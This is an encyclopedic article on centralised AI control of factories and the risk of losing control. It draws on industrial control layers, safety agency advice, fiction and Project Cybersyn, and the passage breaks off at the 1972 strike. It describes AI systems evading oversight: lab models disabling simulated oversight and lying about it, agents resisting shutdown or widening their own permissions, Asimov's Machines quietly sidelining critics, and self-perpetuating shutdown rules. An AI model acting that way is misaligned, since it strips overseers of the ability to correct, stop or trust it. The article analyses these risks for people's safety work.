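# Centralised AI control of factories and the risk that machines outcoordinate people

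## How a factory is controlled, and what losing control of it would mean

Under centralised AI control of factories, one networked AI system would direct robots and human workers across many machines or plants at once. Some writers on AI risk worry that people might be unable to match such a system's coordination, and so be unable to correct it or take production back. The idea of such centralised control is older than modern AI and appears both in fiction and in schemes for planning national economies by computer. Any version of it raises the questions of how central the control is, who sets its aim, who can stop it, and what people lose if they cannot stop it.

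Answering them takes some knowledge of how factories already run, because machines have made most of the second-by-second decisions in them for decades.

### The layers of control in a plant

The basic unit of factory control is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the reading with a target value (the set point), and an actuator such as a valve or motor changes the process to reduce the difference. In a heat-treatment furnace, the loop keeps reading the temperature and adjusting the gas valve for as long as the furnace runs. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes, and people may be unable to keep that pace reliably. The result of one loop can also serve as the set point of another, so a decision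 made in an office can move a valve through a series of loops.

Engineers usually describe this nesting with the Purdue model, which sorts a company's equipment into levels numbered 0 to 5. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies.

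| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | None as such; the devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine, cell or line, chiefly programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one line or process | Models that warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble |
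| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the manufacturing execution system (MES), which schedules and tracks production | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Company-wide business and planning systems | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows and analyse plant data |

Suppose a pump maker receives an urgent order for 200 steel housings by Friday. The company's planning software (levels 4–5) checks stocks and the promised date and assigns the job to one plant. The plant's MES (level 3) schedules the housings ahead of a less urgent batch and reserves steel and a furnace slot for them. At level 2, the supervisory system loads the settings for the part, and an operator confirms the change on a screen. The system then sends the settings as set points to the PLCs at level 1, which run the lathes, the conveyor and the furnace through the sensors and actuators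 at level 0. Counts of finished parts go back up to the MES, and the schedule changes again if a lathe breaks down.

Chemical, refinery and nuclear plants commonly have a safety system separate from this hierarchy. Called a safety instrumented system, it has its own sensors and logic and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically apart from the ordinary controls so that the shutdown would still work if those controls failed, although NIST notes that some newer products combine the two. The separation would matter a great deal in a plant under AI control, because a shutdown system that doesn't depend on the controller's commands still works when the controller goes wrong.

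A single controller is one system, or one set of copies acting on shared aims and information, that decides what many machines, plants or workers do. It would fit best at level 3 or above, where one decision reaches every line. Below that level, fast and dependable controllers already do the job, and CISA warns that AI systems may miss the strict timing that control loops need. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a design in which manager agents running on language models make plans and delegate tasks at the MES level, operator agents one level down issue commands to equipment, and PLCs still do the repetitive work. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that would handle the Friday order itself. It monitors orders, equipment and unfinished work, draws up a new schedule when an urgent job arrives or a machine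 fails, and sends the schedule to the MES to carry out. In its plant in Erlangen, Germany, Siemens has installed a factory manager agent that reads plant data and proposes or starts actions on the line.

The security agencies are more cautious than the designers. They say language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data that has left the plant network, and they prefer arrangements that send data out to an AI system without giving it standing access to that network. They also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to keep language models out of safety decisions almost without exception. In a plant that follows this advice, the AI system proposes the new schedule and a person releases it, whereas the agent in *Industrial Agentic AI* sends its own. The step from adviser to controller is technically small, since it only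 requires permission to write to level 3.

In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their physical skill lags behind. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists reasoning about physical space among the things that leading systems still find hard. A single AI controller would therefore probably take over a factory's schedule well before it could do without human workers, so until then it would have to direct people as well as robots.

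### Automation, central control and aims

People arguing about AI-run factories often conflate three things that can occur separately: machines doing the work, decisions about the work being made in one place, and an agent pursuing its own aims.

Automation doesn't require central control. In small installations, according to NIST, programmable logic controllers (PLCs) can run a process in closed loops with minimal human involvement, generally without a central server or operator screen. AI agents can also work without central control. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) paired each module of a factory with its own agent. The agents exchanged messages to coordinate and received live updates on the state of the factory. They diagnosed faults without being programmed with rules for handling failures.

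Central control does not require machines. Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, used clerks, paper and telephones to set output targets for factories across the country.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had given the agent an aim that nobody intended, though it ran no factory and directed nobody. Having an aim in this sense doesn't imply consciousness. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as having goals whenever its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, just as one can speak of a corporation wanting profit.

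A single controller combines central control with automated decision-making. It may or may not have aims of its own. A scheduler that faithfully maximises whatever aim its owner sets is still a single controller, and the problem then lies in the owner's choice of aim. A hundred plants with an agent each look decentralised, but if the agents are copies that share aims and information, they amount to one controller. Even without shared aims, agents with the same underlying model can fail in the same way at the same time, and errors can pass from one agent to the next. Bengio and colleagues add that evidence for such failures in deployed systems was still limited when they wrote.

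People could lose to a single controller because it plans better than they do. They could also be outcoordinated, which means that the other side gathers information, agrees and acts jointly faster or more reliably. Ten plant managers might each plan as well as the AI system they want to overrule and still lose to it in this way. To respond together, they need calls, meetings and some confidence that nobody will break ranks to keep a customer's order. Ten copies of one AI system with a shared schedule can skip most of that.

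The remedies differ too. Better advice helps against a cleverer opponent, but it does little for ten managers who cannot agree in time. An emergency stop that any one of them may use alone removes the need to agree.

However, machines do not automatically coordinate well. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, lists model tendencies that could give rise to large-scale risk. These include collusion with other AI systems, but also conflict and poor coordination with them.

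### What counts as losing control

In industry, "loss of control" has an old and fairly narrow meaning. NIST lists "loss of view and loss of control" among the effects of blocked or delayed information in a plant. Loss of view means operators can no longer see what the process is doing, and loss of control means their commands no longer take effect. Definitions of loss of control for AI are broader, and they disagree in ways that matter for a factory.

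In the European Commission's code, loss of control covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code also lists the ability to control physical systems as a possible source of risk.

Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the first edition of their report, which spoke of "no clear path" to regaining control. The newer version makes cost part of the test. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this outcome is, with some considering it implausible and others thinking human extinction possible. They disagree because they have different expectations about what AI systems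 will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them.

Chin and colleagues start from people instead. Control, for them, is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. They break it into four parts, each of which has a plain meaning on a factory floor:

- People must be able to set goals and change them. A manager who cannot alter the week's output target has lost this part.
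- The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening must work. A screen that shows yesterday's furnace temperature breaks it.
- The system needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. Three planners facing forty breakdowns at once do not have it.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A scheduling agent that pursues on-time delivery by skipping maintenance fails here.

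Control in this sense is always held by a particular person or group at a particular level, so a night shift can lose it while the company keeps it. Disruption alone can cause the loss, without superintelligence or an AI system that gains the control people lose.

Two invented cases show how the definitions differ. In one, an agent keeps changing the settings on a line despite the night shift's attempts to stop it, until engineers cut the power in the morning. The shift could not reliably shut the model down, so the case fits the Commission's wording. It does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because the engineers regained control easily. In the other case, the AI scheduler stops working and the plant stands idle for a month because nobody remembers how to schedule by hand. No model is out of control, but the company has lost the ability to make its products, and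 only Chin and colleagues would call that a loss of control. Their definition is so broad that a long power cut could also qualify, and they accept that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. But a company risks an idle plant when it hands its planning to one system, and a definition that covers only the model's behaviour misses that risk. CISA recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation for every process that involves AI.

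Most of these definitions leave out time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes it. The paper studies AI agents that write code inside a frontier AI company, and it defines loss of control there as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. One gap it flags is a 30-minute monitoring delay, which is long compared with the speed at which agents act. In a factory, a check that runs half an hour late is good enough for next month's production plan but useless for a furnace. For industrial purposes, loss of control is therefore best understood as a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system in the time that matters, and that time depends on the layer of control.

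Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines human control, for instance by giving false information or resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In passive loss of control, people stop overseeing the system because it usually works or because they no longer have time to check it. Factories are prone to this. CISA expects operators who rely heavily on AI to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

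Whether a loss of control is active or passive does not determine how quickly it happens. Barrett and colleagues, who work with STPA, a hazard-analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control, report that the literature distinguishes decisive loss, an overt and quick takeover, from accumulative loss, in which weaknesses build up until some trigger causes the system to fail. An active loss could be gradual if an agent widened its own permissions a little each month. A workforce can also lose its skills over ten years and find out in a single night, so that a gradual loss looks sudden. Carlucci and colleagues describe how gradual loss can happen when ordinary variation in daily work wears down the safeguards without any dramatic failure. They also found that the public safety documents of AI companies included a named authority for expanding an AI system's deployment but none for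 reducing it.

The threat to a given plant depends heavily on the setting. Bengio and colleagues single out the systems the AI interacts with, the channels through which it can act, and its permissions. A plant's owners settle much of this when they decide which levels an agent may read from and which it may write to.

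## Four stories of machines that run industry

The picture of a factory as one great machine, with people among its parts, is much older than the programmable controller. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), Andrew Ure, a chemist who defended the British factory owners, held that the most perfect manufacture does without manual labour entirely. He described the factory as "a vast automaton" made up of mechanical organs and intellectual ones, the workers, all subordinate to a single moving force. Karl Marx adopted the image in *Capital Volume One* (1867), writing of a "mechanical monster" whose body fills whole factories. In *The Factory*, a section of the same chapter on machinery, he noted that Ure had given two definitions, one in which workers tend a system of machines and another in which the automaton is in charge and the workers are its conscious organs. Marx thought the first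 could describe any large-scale use of machinery, while the second described its use by capital. The steam engine at the centre of this automaton turned every loom in the mill but did not decide what any of them wove, and people could shut it off. Four twentieth-century writers imagined machinery that also made the decisions, and each described a different way for people to lose control of it.

### Karel Čapek: every robot comes from one factory

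Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920, English version 1923) gave English the word "robot". English-speaking audiences first encountered it in Paul Selver's version, which, according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, merges two robot characters into one and considerably tones down the ending. The robots are artificial people rather than metal machines. A company on a remote island makes these workers from living matter mixed in vats and ships them all over the world. A robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Busman, the company's business manager, expects any factory that doesn't buy robots to go out of business.

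Only the company has the formula, a manuscript by the inventor, old Rossum, so it controls how many robots exist, but its customers decide what they do. Town councils use them to sweep streets, manufacturers use them to run mills, and governments use them as soldiers. The people involved also have different aims. Harry Domin, the general manager, wants to abolish drudgery and make all of mankind an aristocracy served by machines, while his shareholders want dividends and the governments want armies.

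Ten years into the story, human births have stopped, apparently because people have become superfluous. Universities petition for a limit on robot production, but the shareholders refuse, governments press for more, and manufacturers order robots "like mad". Dr Gall, who runs the research department, thinks that people would stone anyone who demanded a complete halt. American workers have already tried smashing the robots, and other people gave the robots guns to use against the workers. When the robots have surrounded the managers' house, Busman says, "It's the demand that controls the output." Nobody is in a position to stop the system, even long before the robots rebel, because nobody runs it.

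The revolt gives the robots a controller of their own, an organisation founded by robots in the French port of Havre that calls on robots everywhere to join. They seize firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. The managers on the island hear nothing for a week. When the mail boat docks at half past eleven, on schedule, they celebrate, because they take its punctuality as proof that human order has held. But the boat could run on time whoever was in charge, and robots are now running it. Its only cargo is leaflets ordering all robots to kill mankind, spare the factories, railways and mines, and then return to work.

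Čapek offers two explanations of the revolt. Gall confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more human. Helena, Domin's wife, had asked him to, hoping that the robots would then understand people better. Busman calculates that only about one robot in a million was altered and calls this of no consequence. He thinks the sheer number of robots made the outcome certain. The two explanations are compatible if a few leaders can direct a mass that obeys at once, and Radius, one of the altered robots, does lead the attack on the house.

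Domin has a fallback, because even the best robots last only about twenty years and they cannot make more without the manuscript. Six months earlier he ordered a gunboat, planning to sail away with the manuscript and dictate terms within a month. The robots take the gunboat before he can board it. The managers then agree to trade the manuscript for safe passage, but find that Helena burned both copies that morning to put an end to the factory. Domin's bargaining position was sound, since a year later the robots offer the whole earth for the formula. They make the offer to Alquist, the company's builder and the last man alive, who does not know it. They have mined a billion tons of coal, nine million spindles are running, and they have no room left for what they make. The people lost their only means of pressure because they kept it in a single strongbox, where one person acting alone could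 destroy it.

Domin also has a plan to keep robots from uniting. While he still believes the revolt has collapsed, he announces that the company will open a factory in every country and make "National Robots", each kind with its own colour and language, so that robots from different factories will be strangers to one another. The managers will then stir up misunderstandings until every robot hates every robot with a different factory mark, which he expects will keep humanity safe.

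This is an early proposal for preventing machines from coordinating, and it has the right targets. Agents that want to act together need to exchange messages and trust each other, and National Robots could do neither. The plan would also make it less likely that all the machines go wrong together, as copies of one AI model can. Gall partly recognises this when he looks at the silent crowd outside and says he and his colleagues made the robots' faces too much alike.

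But other details in the play count against the plan:

- Robots learn languages easily. Domin's own typist, the robot Sulla, knows four.
- Robots that hate each other are dangerous to bystanders. Governments already use robots as soldiers against each other, and one army of them has killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory.
- A factory in every country would need the formula in every country. Domin would lose the monopoly that gives him his hold over the robots.
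- All robots would still stand in the same relation to the people who own them, so they would keep a common cause even without a common language.

The plan never gets a trial. Domin explains it minutes before he reads the leaflet, by which time the robots have already agreed.

### Isaac Asimov: advice that nobody refuses

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four giant computers called the Machines plan the world economy, one for each of four regions, and have no need to revolt. Like all of Asimov's robots, they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Their builders gave them that aim, and Earth has had no war or serious want since.

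The Machines act only through people, who give them data and do what the results call for. Ching Hso-lin, who administers the Eastern Region with its 1.7 billion inhabitants, says his job is largely a sinecure, because the Machine there works out how to feed them on two thousand strains of yeast. Lincoln Ngoma, his counterpart in the Tropics, insists that his Machine only saves labour and that his region could manage without it, though more slowly. Yet he too follows its results. A person still formally approves whatever the Machine proposes, as the security agencies advise for factories today. Asimov shows that this offers little protection once people have no grounds to refuse.

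The trouble that starts the story is small. In the Eastern Region, waste from faulty supply or demand has risen from about a thousandth of one percent of turnover to just under a tenth of one percent. Ching puts this down to complexity, since the yeast industry has grown twentyfold. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, tours the regions and collects odd cases:

- Rama Vrasayana ran an iodine plant in the East. The Machine let a rival with a better process open in the same city and never warned him to modernise or merge. He lost the plant and now works for the rival as an engineer, with less pay and responsibility.
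- Francisco Villafranca was the engineer in charge of a canal in Mexico. A cutting caved in, nobody died, and the work fell two months behind. He swore that he had followed the Machine's figures. When his superiors ran his data again, the answer came out differently. They offered him a lower post and he quit.
- Consolidated Cinnabar, a Northern company, controlled the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain. Output fell badly, and the company is selling to local owners, who the European administrator thinks will follow the Machine more faithfully.

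Each administrator has an ordinary explanation. Asked about the errors, the Machine answers only that "the matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley notices that the people and companies that came off badly have ties to the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines. He concludes that its members are disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he wants to suppress the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, thinks the Machines are making the errors on purpose. She argues that the First Law has widened for them because they work for humanity as a whole. Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* quotes her version: "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". Destroying the Machines would do humanity great harm, so they protect themselves by making small errors that remove their opponents from positions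 of influence and barely hurt anyone else. LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict* quotes the story as saying they have been "quietly taking care of the only elements left that threaten them".

Calvin's inference explains why the errors are so slight, why Vrasayana and Villafranca were each offered a lesser post rather than ruined, and why the Machine won't discuss the errors, since the knowledge would only make people angry. But it rests on a handful of cases that Byerley picked because they looked suspicious. He doesn't report how many members of the Society prospered in the same months, or how many loyal managers lost a plant to a better process. The strongest evidence is Villafranca's claim that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time. His superiors check this by running the data again, which can only show what the Machine answers now.

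People here fail to notice what the Machines are doing. They also can't use one Machine to check another, because each Machine treats the others' results as correct data. Calvin makes this point about errors, but it applies equally to deception. Four computers that share an aim and rely on each other's output in this way amount to a single controller.

When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one. It was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it did not understand, and now, she says, the Machines understand them. Her reply overlooks that a drought or a slump may ruin critics of the economic system but does not single them out, whereas opposing the Machines lowers a person's chances of holding any post from which to oppose them. The most obvious way of correcting the system therefore becomes less effective as people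 use it.

### Kurt Vonnegut: the machines come back

Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), depicts an automated America without robot rulers. While most Americans were away fighting a third world war, managers and engineers at home designed factories that needed only a few workers. Ten years after the war, a huge computer named EPICAC XIV determines how much of everything the country will produce and how many people of each skill it needs. Test scores sort people into a small class of managers and engineers and a large remainder whose labour the economy doesn't need. Tapes of recorded movements, rather than EPICAC, run the machine tools in each plant. One tape records the movements of Rudy Hertz, a master machinist, and the lathes have repeated them without him ever since. The title refers to the piano that plays itself from a punched roll.

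Control is therefore centralised in two ways. One computer makes the national plan, and whoever keeps the tapes now has the skill that used to be spread among thousands of machinists. The second change does more to reduce the workers' chances of resisting, because they gain nothing by striking once their movements are on tape.

Managers and engineers made output the aim in wartime, when it mattered most, and kept that aim in peacetime. EPICAC can calculate how many people the economy needs, but the Shah of Bratpuhr, a foreign ruler touring the country, wants someone to ask it what people are for. Vonnegut did not think that anyone had meant harm. In a 1973 interview with *Playboy* he traced the book to General Electric, where he worked after the Second World War and saw a computer-operated milling machine cut the rotors of jet engines. He thought it made perfect sense to let "a little clicking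 box make all the decisions", though it was too bad for people who got their dignity from their jobs.

A secret movement, the Ghost Shirt Society, starts the revolt. It drugs Paul Proteus, the manager of the works in Ilium, New York, and makes him its figurehead because his late father once ran almost the whole economy and the family name is famous. The police catch him, the government puts him on trial, and riots break out. The rebels stop the factories, but the crowd goes further than the leaders planned and wrecks machinery of every kind, including machines people need to live. The army surrounds the town.

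The people of Ilium then begin to rebuild the machines, though nobody orders them to. At the railway station, a crowd watches happily as a man who is good with his hands repairs a broken soft-drink machine. The leaders see this and give themselves up. They had planned how to stop the factories but not how to run them, and the people most enjoyed using the same skills that had put them out of work.

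In today's AI terms, Vonnegut's *Player Piano* describes a passive loss of control. EPICAC doesn't resist anyone. The government, the army and the managers are all human and could have decided to employ more people at any time. The rebels fail first because other people defeat them, and then because they like machines themselves.

### Philip K. Dick: a network with nobody at the centre

Philip K. Dick's *Autofac* (1955) begins with a factory system that does exactly what its builders asked. During a world war, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics set up a worldwide network of automatic factories, most of them underground, to keep the population supplied. The fighting destroyed the Institute's knowledge of how to communicate with the factories, so nobody can tell them that the war has ended. Driverless trucks keep delivering food, clothing and tools to the settlements while the network uses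 up the planet's minerals. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the growth of the network as a whole.

Three men from the settlements, O'Neill, Perine and Morrison, try to make contact. When they smash a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. When they put the goods back on the truck, it tips them off again. The truck behaves like a control loop with the planned delivery as its set point. Then they taste the milk and spit it out with a great show of disgust, and the truck ejects a complaint form with a list of possible defects. Ticking any of them would set off a routine test, so O'Neill has Morrison write in the blank space that the product is "thoroughly pizzled". The factory cannot process the meaningless word, so it sends a machine that can hold a conversation.

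O'Neill tries to turn the complaint into a request to shut down by explaining that a pizzled product is one made when nobody needs it any longer. The machine replies that people need milk, that there are no cows and that the network owns all the equipment for making a substitute. When O'Neill asks it outright to stop, it cites the shutdown rule, which comes into force only when the network's production "merely duplicates outside production". There is no outside production, and the settlements can't start any because the network has the machines and raw materials they would need. The rule prevents the factories from closing while people still depend on them, but it also makes shutdown depend on outside production, which the network's normal operation prevents.

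Attacking the machine works no better. The settlers beat it to pieces, but a repair team collects the parts and an exact duplicate walks through the door. O'Neill expects that an attack would only make the network build more defences. When he once broke through the Chicago factory's fence and stole some data tapes, the factory put up a better fence.

He then uses the factories' search for materials to start a fight between them. The settlements compare their lists of undelivered orders to work out what each factory is short of, and find that Detroit and Pittsburgh both lack tungsten and have overlapping search areas. So the settlers strip tungsten from cutting tools, surgical instruments and electrical switches and pile it up at a point equally far from both. Machines from different factories normally ignore each other, but after Pittsburgh's arrive first and start carting the metal away,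 a search machine from Detroit rams the leading cart. Both factories send reinforcements and then weapons, they start to recruit allies, and all deliveries to people stop.

The trick works, but after thirteen months the factories have bombed each other to ruins, and the assembly lines that the settlers hoped to take over have melted into slag. The settlements have fallen back on handmade tools and horse-drawn carts. O'Neill and Morrison find one sealed level still working beneath the wreck of the Kansas City factory. It is firing small capsules of tiny machines into the air, and the machines begin to build a miniature factory where they land. O'Neill wonders whether some of the capsules might reach escape velocity.

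Dick explained in 1976 that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might develop the survival instinct of living things. The story works without such an instinct, though, because a factory ordered to keep people supplied in wartime has to repair damage, secure materials and replace lost plants. Gordon Seidoh Worley later took the story's title for "The Autofac Era", an essay about an economy of automated companies.

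### What a centre changes

The stories differ on whether central control makes machines harder to stop. A centre gives people something to seize or withhold. Čapek's managers would have had power over the robots for as long as they held the manuscript. The autofacs are the least centralised of the four systems and the hardest to switch off, because the Institute that could have sent an order to all of them is gone and each factory carries the complete set of rules.

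The autofac network is also the easiest to set against itself. The autofacs are equal in every respect, but each one collects tungsten for its own use, so two factories following identical rules come into conflict when both need the same heap of metal. Asimov's Machines pursue the good of humanity as a whole, which none of them can gain at another's expense. Machines of the same design therefore don't automatically cooperate. Much depends on whether they aim for the same result or each for its own share of it.

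Domin and O'Neill both want to divide the machines. Domin would have to create hatred between them, whereas O'Neill only has to bring out a conflict already in the rules. O'Neill's success shows the harm Domin's plan might have done, because people who depend on machines for food and tools cannot stay out of a war between them.

*R.U.R.* is the only one of the four stories in which machines plainly outcoordinate people. The robots act on one order as soon as they receive it, while governments, shareholders and manufacturers each keep pursuing their own advantage. In *Autofac* the people coordinate better, pooling their order lists and scrap metal across settlements while the factories destroy one another. They still lose, because the network had been doing everything for them and they can't yet do it themselves. Vonnegut's rebels have the same problem the morning after the riot. Better coordination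 would help people stop a system, but they would also need a way to live without it.

In three of the stories, the machines gain their power through war. Governments arm Čapek's robots, and Vonnegut's and Dick's factories are wartime measures that continue after the war. In Asimov's story, people instead surrender control to the Machines in exchange for peace and plenty.

### Mechanisms and plot devices

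These stories are not evidence about real factories, because an author decides what happens in them. Čapek could have had the mail boat bring good news instead. But each plot depends on at least one mechanism that would work the same way in reality, if it exists, and on devices that bring the story to its end.

| Story | Mechanism that could be tested | A possible test | Assumption that serves the plot |
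|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Machines that differ in language and origin cannot easily unite | Compare secret cooperation among copies of one AI model with that among models from different makers | Only two copies of the formula exist, and Helena burns both on the day of the attack |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | A planner can sideline its critics through errors that look ordinary | Submit the same plan under different names and compare the advice | The Machines are practically infallible, so every error must have a purpose |
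| *Player Piano* | People restore automation even after they have broken it | Study what workers and firms do after a long breakdown or a strike against new machinery | The crowd destroys everything in one outburst |
| *Autofac* | A system's normal operation can prevent its own shutdown condition from ever coming true | Work through the shutdown rules and simulate the plant under each of them | Factories can repair, arm and rebuild themselves without any outside supplier |

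The autofac's rule is the easiest of these to examine because it is a matter of logic. An engineer can list the conditions under which a controller stops and check whether the controller's own actions influence any of them. A scheduling agent that hands over to human planners only when their forecasts beat its own has the same flaw as the autofac's rule if the planners no longer see the data they need to make forecasts. The solution is a way to stop the controller that does not depend on any condition it can influence, as with the separate safety systems in chemical plants.

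Asimov's case is harder, because a test with different names finds bias only if the planner cannot tell it is a test, and a planner as capable as the Machines probably could. Fixed records would help more. If Villafranca had held a dated copy of the first answer that neither he nor the Machine could alter, his superiors would have had to explain why it differed from the second. The audit would also need to cover a fair sample of decisions, including those that went well for the Machine's opponents. It could still miss small, rare errors, because a planner that makes ten thousand decisions a month needs to turn only a few of them against a particular person.

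Experimenters can test Čapek's idea by measuring whether AI agents from different makers are worse at cooperating against instructions than copies of one model, and then whether the difference survives when the agents share a language and a common interest. The play suggests that it would not survive for long. AI models from rival companies can already exchange messages in ordinary English, so a barrier like the one Domin had in mind would have to restrict the channels between them.

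Supervisors at any plant could make his mistake with the mail boat. They often judge an automated system by whether output arrives on time, but a system they no longer control may still deliver on time. A better check is to ask for something that only a plant under human control would do, such as stopping a line at an hour that nobody announced in advance.

Some assumptions fall between mechanism and plot device. Factories that build factories let Dick conveniently undo O'Neill's victory on the last page, but some forecasters now treat them as a serious possibility. The robots' hatred of people drives the plot of *R.U.R.*, but the other three stories don't need it. Asimov's Machines are benevolent, Vonnegut's computer has no intentions, and Dick's autofac network keeps people supplied for as long as it can.

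## Project Cybersyn: one control room for Chile's state industry

Two decades after Asimov imagined computers planning the world economy, Chile's government asked a British consultant to help it run its factories with a computer. Salvador Allende, a socialist, had become president in November 1970 and begun to nationalise industry. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 other private firms. Workers sometimes forced it to act by seizing their factories, and less than a quarter of the firms it expropriated in the first year had been on its list of firms to nationalise. The government replaced the old managers with appointees called interventors, sharing the posts equally among the coalition parties, and some workers refused to take orders from managers from other parties. Economic statistics took six months to collect, so CORFO, the state development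 agency responsible for these firms, had little idea what they were currently producing.

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in the third-highest post at CORFO, wrote to Stafford Beer for advice. Beer was known for applying cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to company management. He came to Santiago in November and helped design what the team later named Project Cybersyn. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) reconstructs the project from Beer's papers and from interviews with people who worked on it. When Beer explained the plan to President Allende, Allende insisted that the system should decentralise power, involve workers and counter bureaucracy. Beer thought his design could do this. It had five levels, based on the human nervous system. The lower three ran daily operations, while the upper two planned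 ahead and stepped in only when the lower ones could not solve a problem.

### From the mill to the control room

The project could use only one mainframe computer, so the team linked the factories to it by telex, a network of machines that type out messages sent over telephone lines or by satellite. According to *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's 2011 book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, the state telecommunications company had 400 of these machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed.

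Engineers visited the plants, drew flow charts of their production and chose about five variables for each plant to report, such as the energy or raw materials it used. One variable was "social unease", measured as the share of the workforce absent that day.

Suppose that output falls at a textile mill. In Beer's design, the problem would travel upwards like this:

1. The mill sends its figures to Santiago by telex, once a day.
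2. Technicians run the figures through Cyberstride, a set of programs on the mainframe that holds a normal range for each variable and discards any value inside it.
3. Cyberstride works out what kind of change an abnormal value represents. If output drops from ten tonnes to eight and then returns to ten, the trouble has passed. If it stays at eight, a machine may have broken down, and if it falls further to seven and six, the trouble is growing. The software uses Bayesian statistics, which means that it revises the probability of each explanation as new figures arrive.
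4. The mill's interventor, and nobody else, receives a warning. He has a fixed time to deal with the problem as he sees fit.
5. If he fails, the warning goes to the committee for the textile sector, and from there to CORFO's general management.
6. The hardest problems go to senior officials in the operations room, where seven chairs stand in a circle surrounded by screens. The officials can move resources between firms, after first trying out their ideas on CHECO, a computer simulation of the Chilean economy.

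Beer called choosing the time limit in the fourth step "designing freedom". If the limit was too short, the centre would in effect run the mill, and if it was too long, a shortage of cloth could spread to the mill's customers before anyone else knew.

### What ran and what did not

The telex network was the only part that the government used regularly. Cyberstride produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, and by May 1973 the system at least partly covered 26.7 percent of the nationalised firms, and these brought in half of the sector's revenue. But the project team had to keep reminding managers to send their figures. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, discussing Medina's book in his notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022), concludes that results came back too slowly for the software to be of any use in catching problems early.

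The simulation never got beyond experiments. The team finished a prototype of the operations room in late December 1972, but it never went into operation. Its screens showed slides, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. The most useful regular product was a simple daily report that CORFO staff sent Allende from late 1972. It covered production, transport and points of crisis, based on data only a few days old.

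The rule meant to protect the factories' independence, which gave them a limited time to fix a problem before the centre was told, also failed in practice. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. Medina's book, according to Shalizi, describes staff alerting the firm, the telex room and the project's director at the same time. In both accounts, the centre did not wait for the factory to try first. Nothing technical kept the warnings from the centre during the time limit, so the rule depended on staff choosing not to pass them on.

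Workers had little say in Cybersyn, and most never knew it existed. The engineers were instructed to build their models with workers' committees, but often dealt with management instead. *cybernetics and planned economies* (2018) quotes one engineer who called the modelling "top down" and said it did not involve talking to the person at the spinning machine.

Beer knew his tools would serve whatever aims their owners had. He warned that if a government took some of the tools and dropped the rest of the design, they could become "instruments of oppression". In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. In Chile, almost anyone involved could stop Cybersyn. The appliance maker MADEMSA stopped working on it when its interventor left. After the military coup of 11 September 1973, officers tried and failed to understand the system, then dismantled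 the operations room. This had little effect on the factories, because Cybersyn had only sent warnings and never operated a machine.

### The truck owners' strike of October 1972

The telex network proved useful during a national strike, an emergency that Beer had not designed it for. The strike began in the remote southern province of Aisén, where, according to the collection *Chile*, people who owned one or two trucks feared a planned state trucking agency. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined as it spread across the country. Americas Quarterly describes the strike as CIA-supported. The strikers wanted to halt the economy by stopping the distribution of goods.

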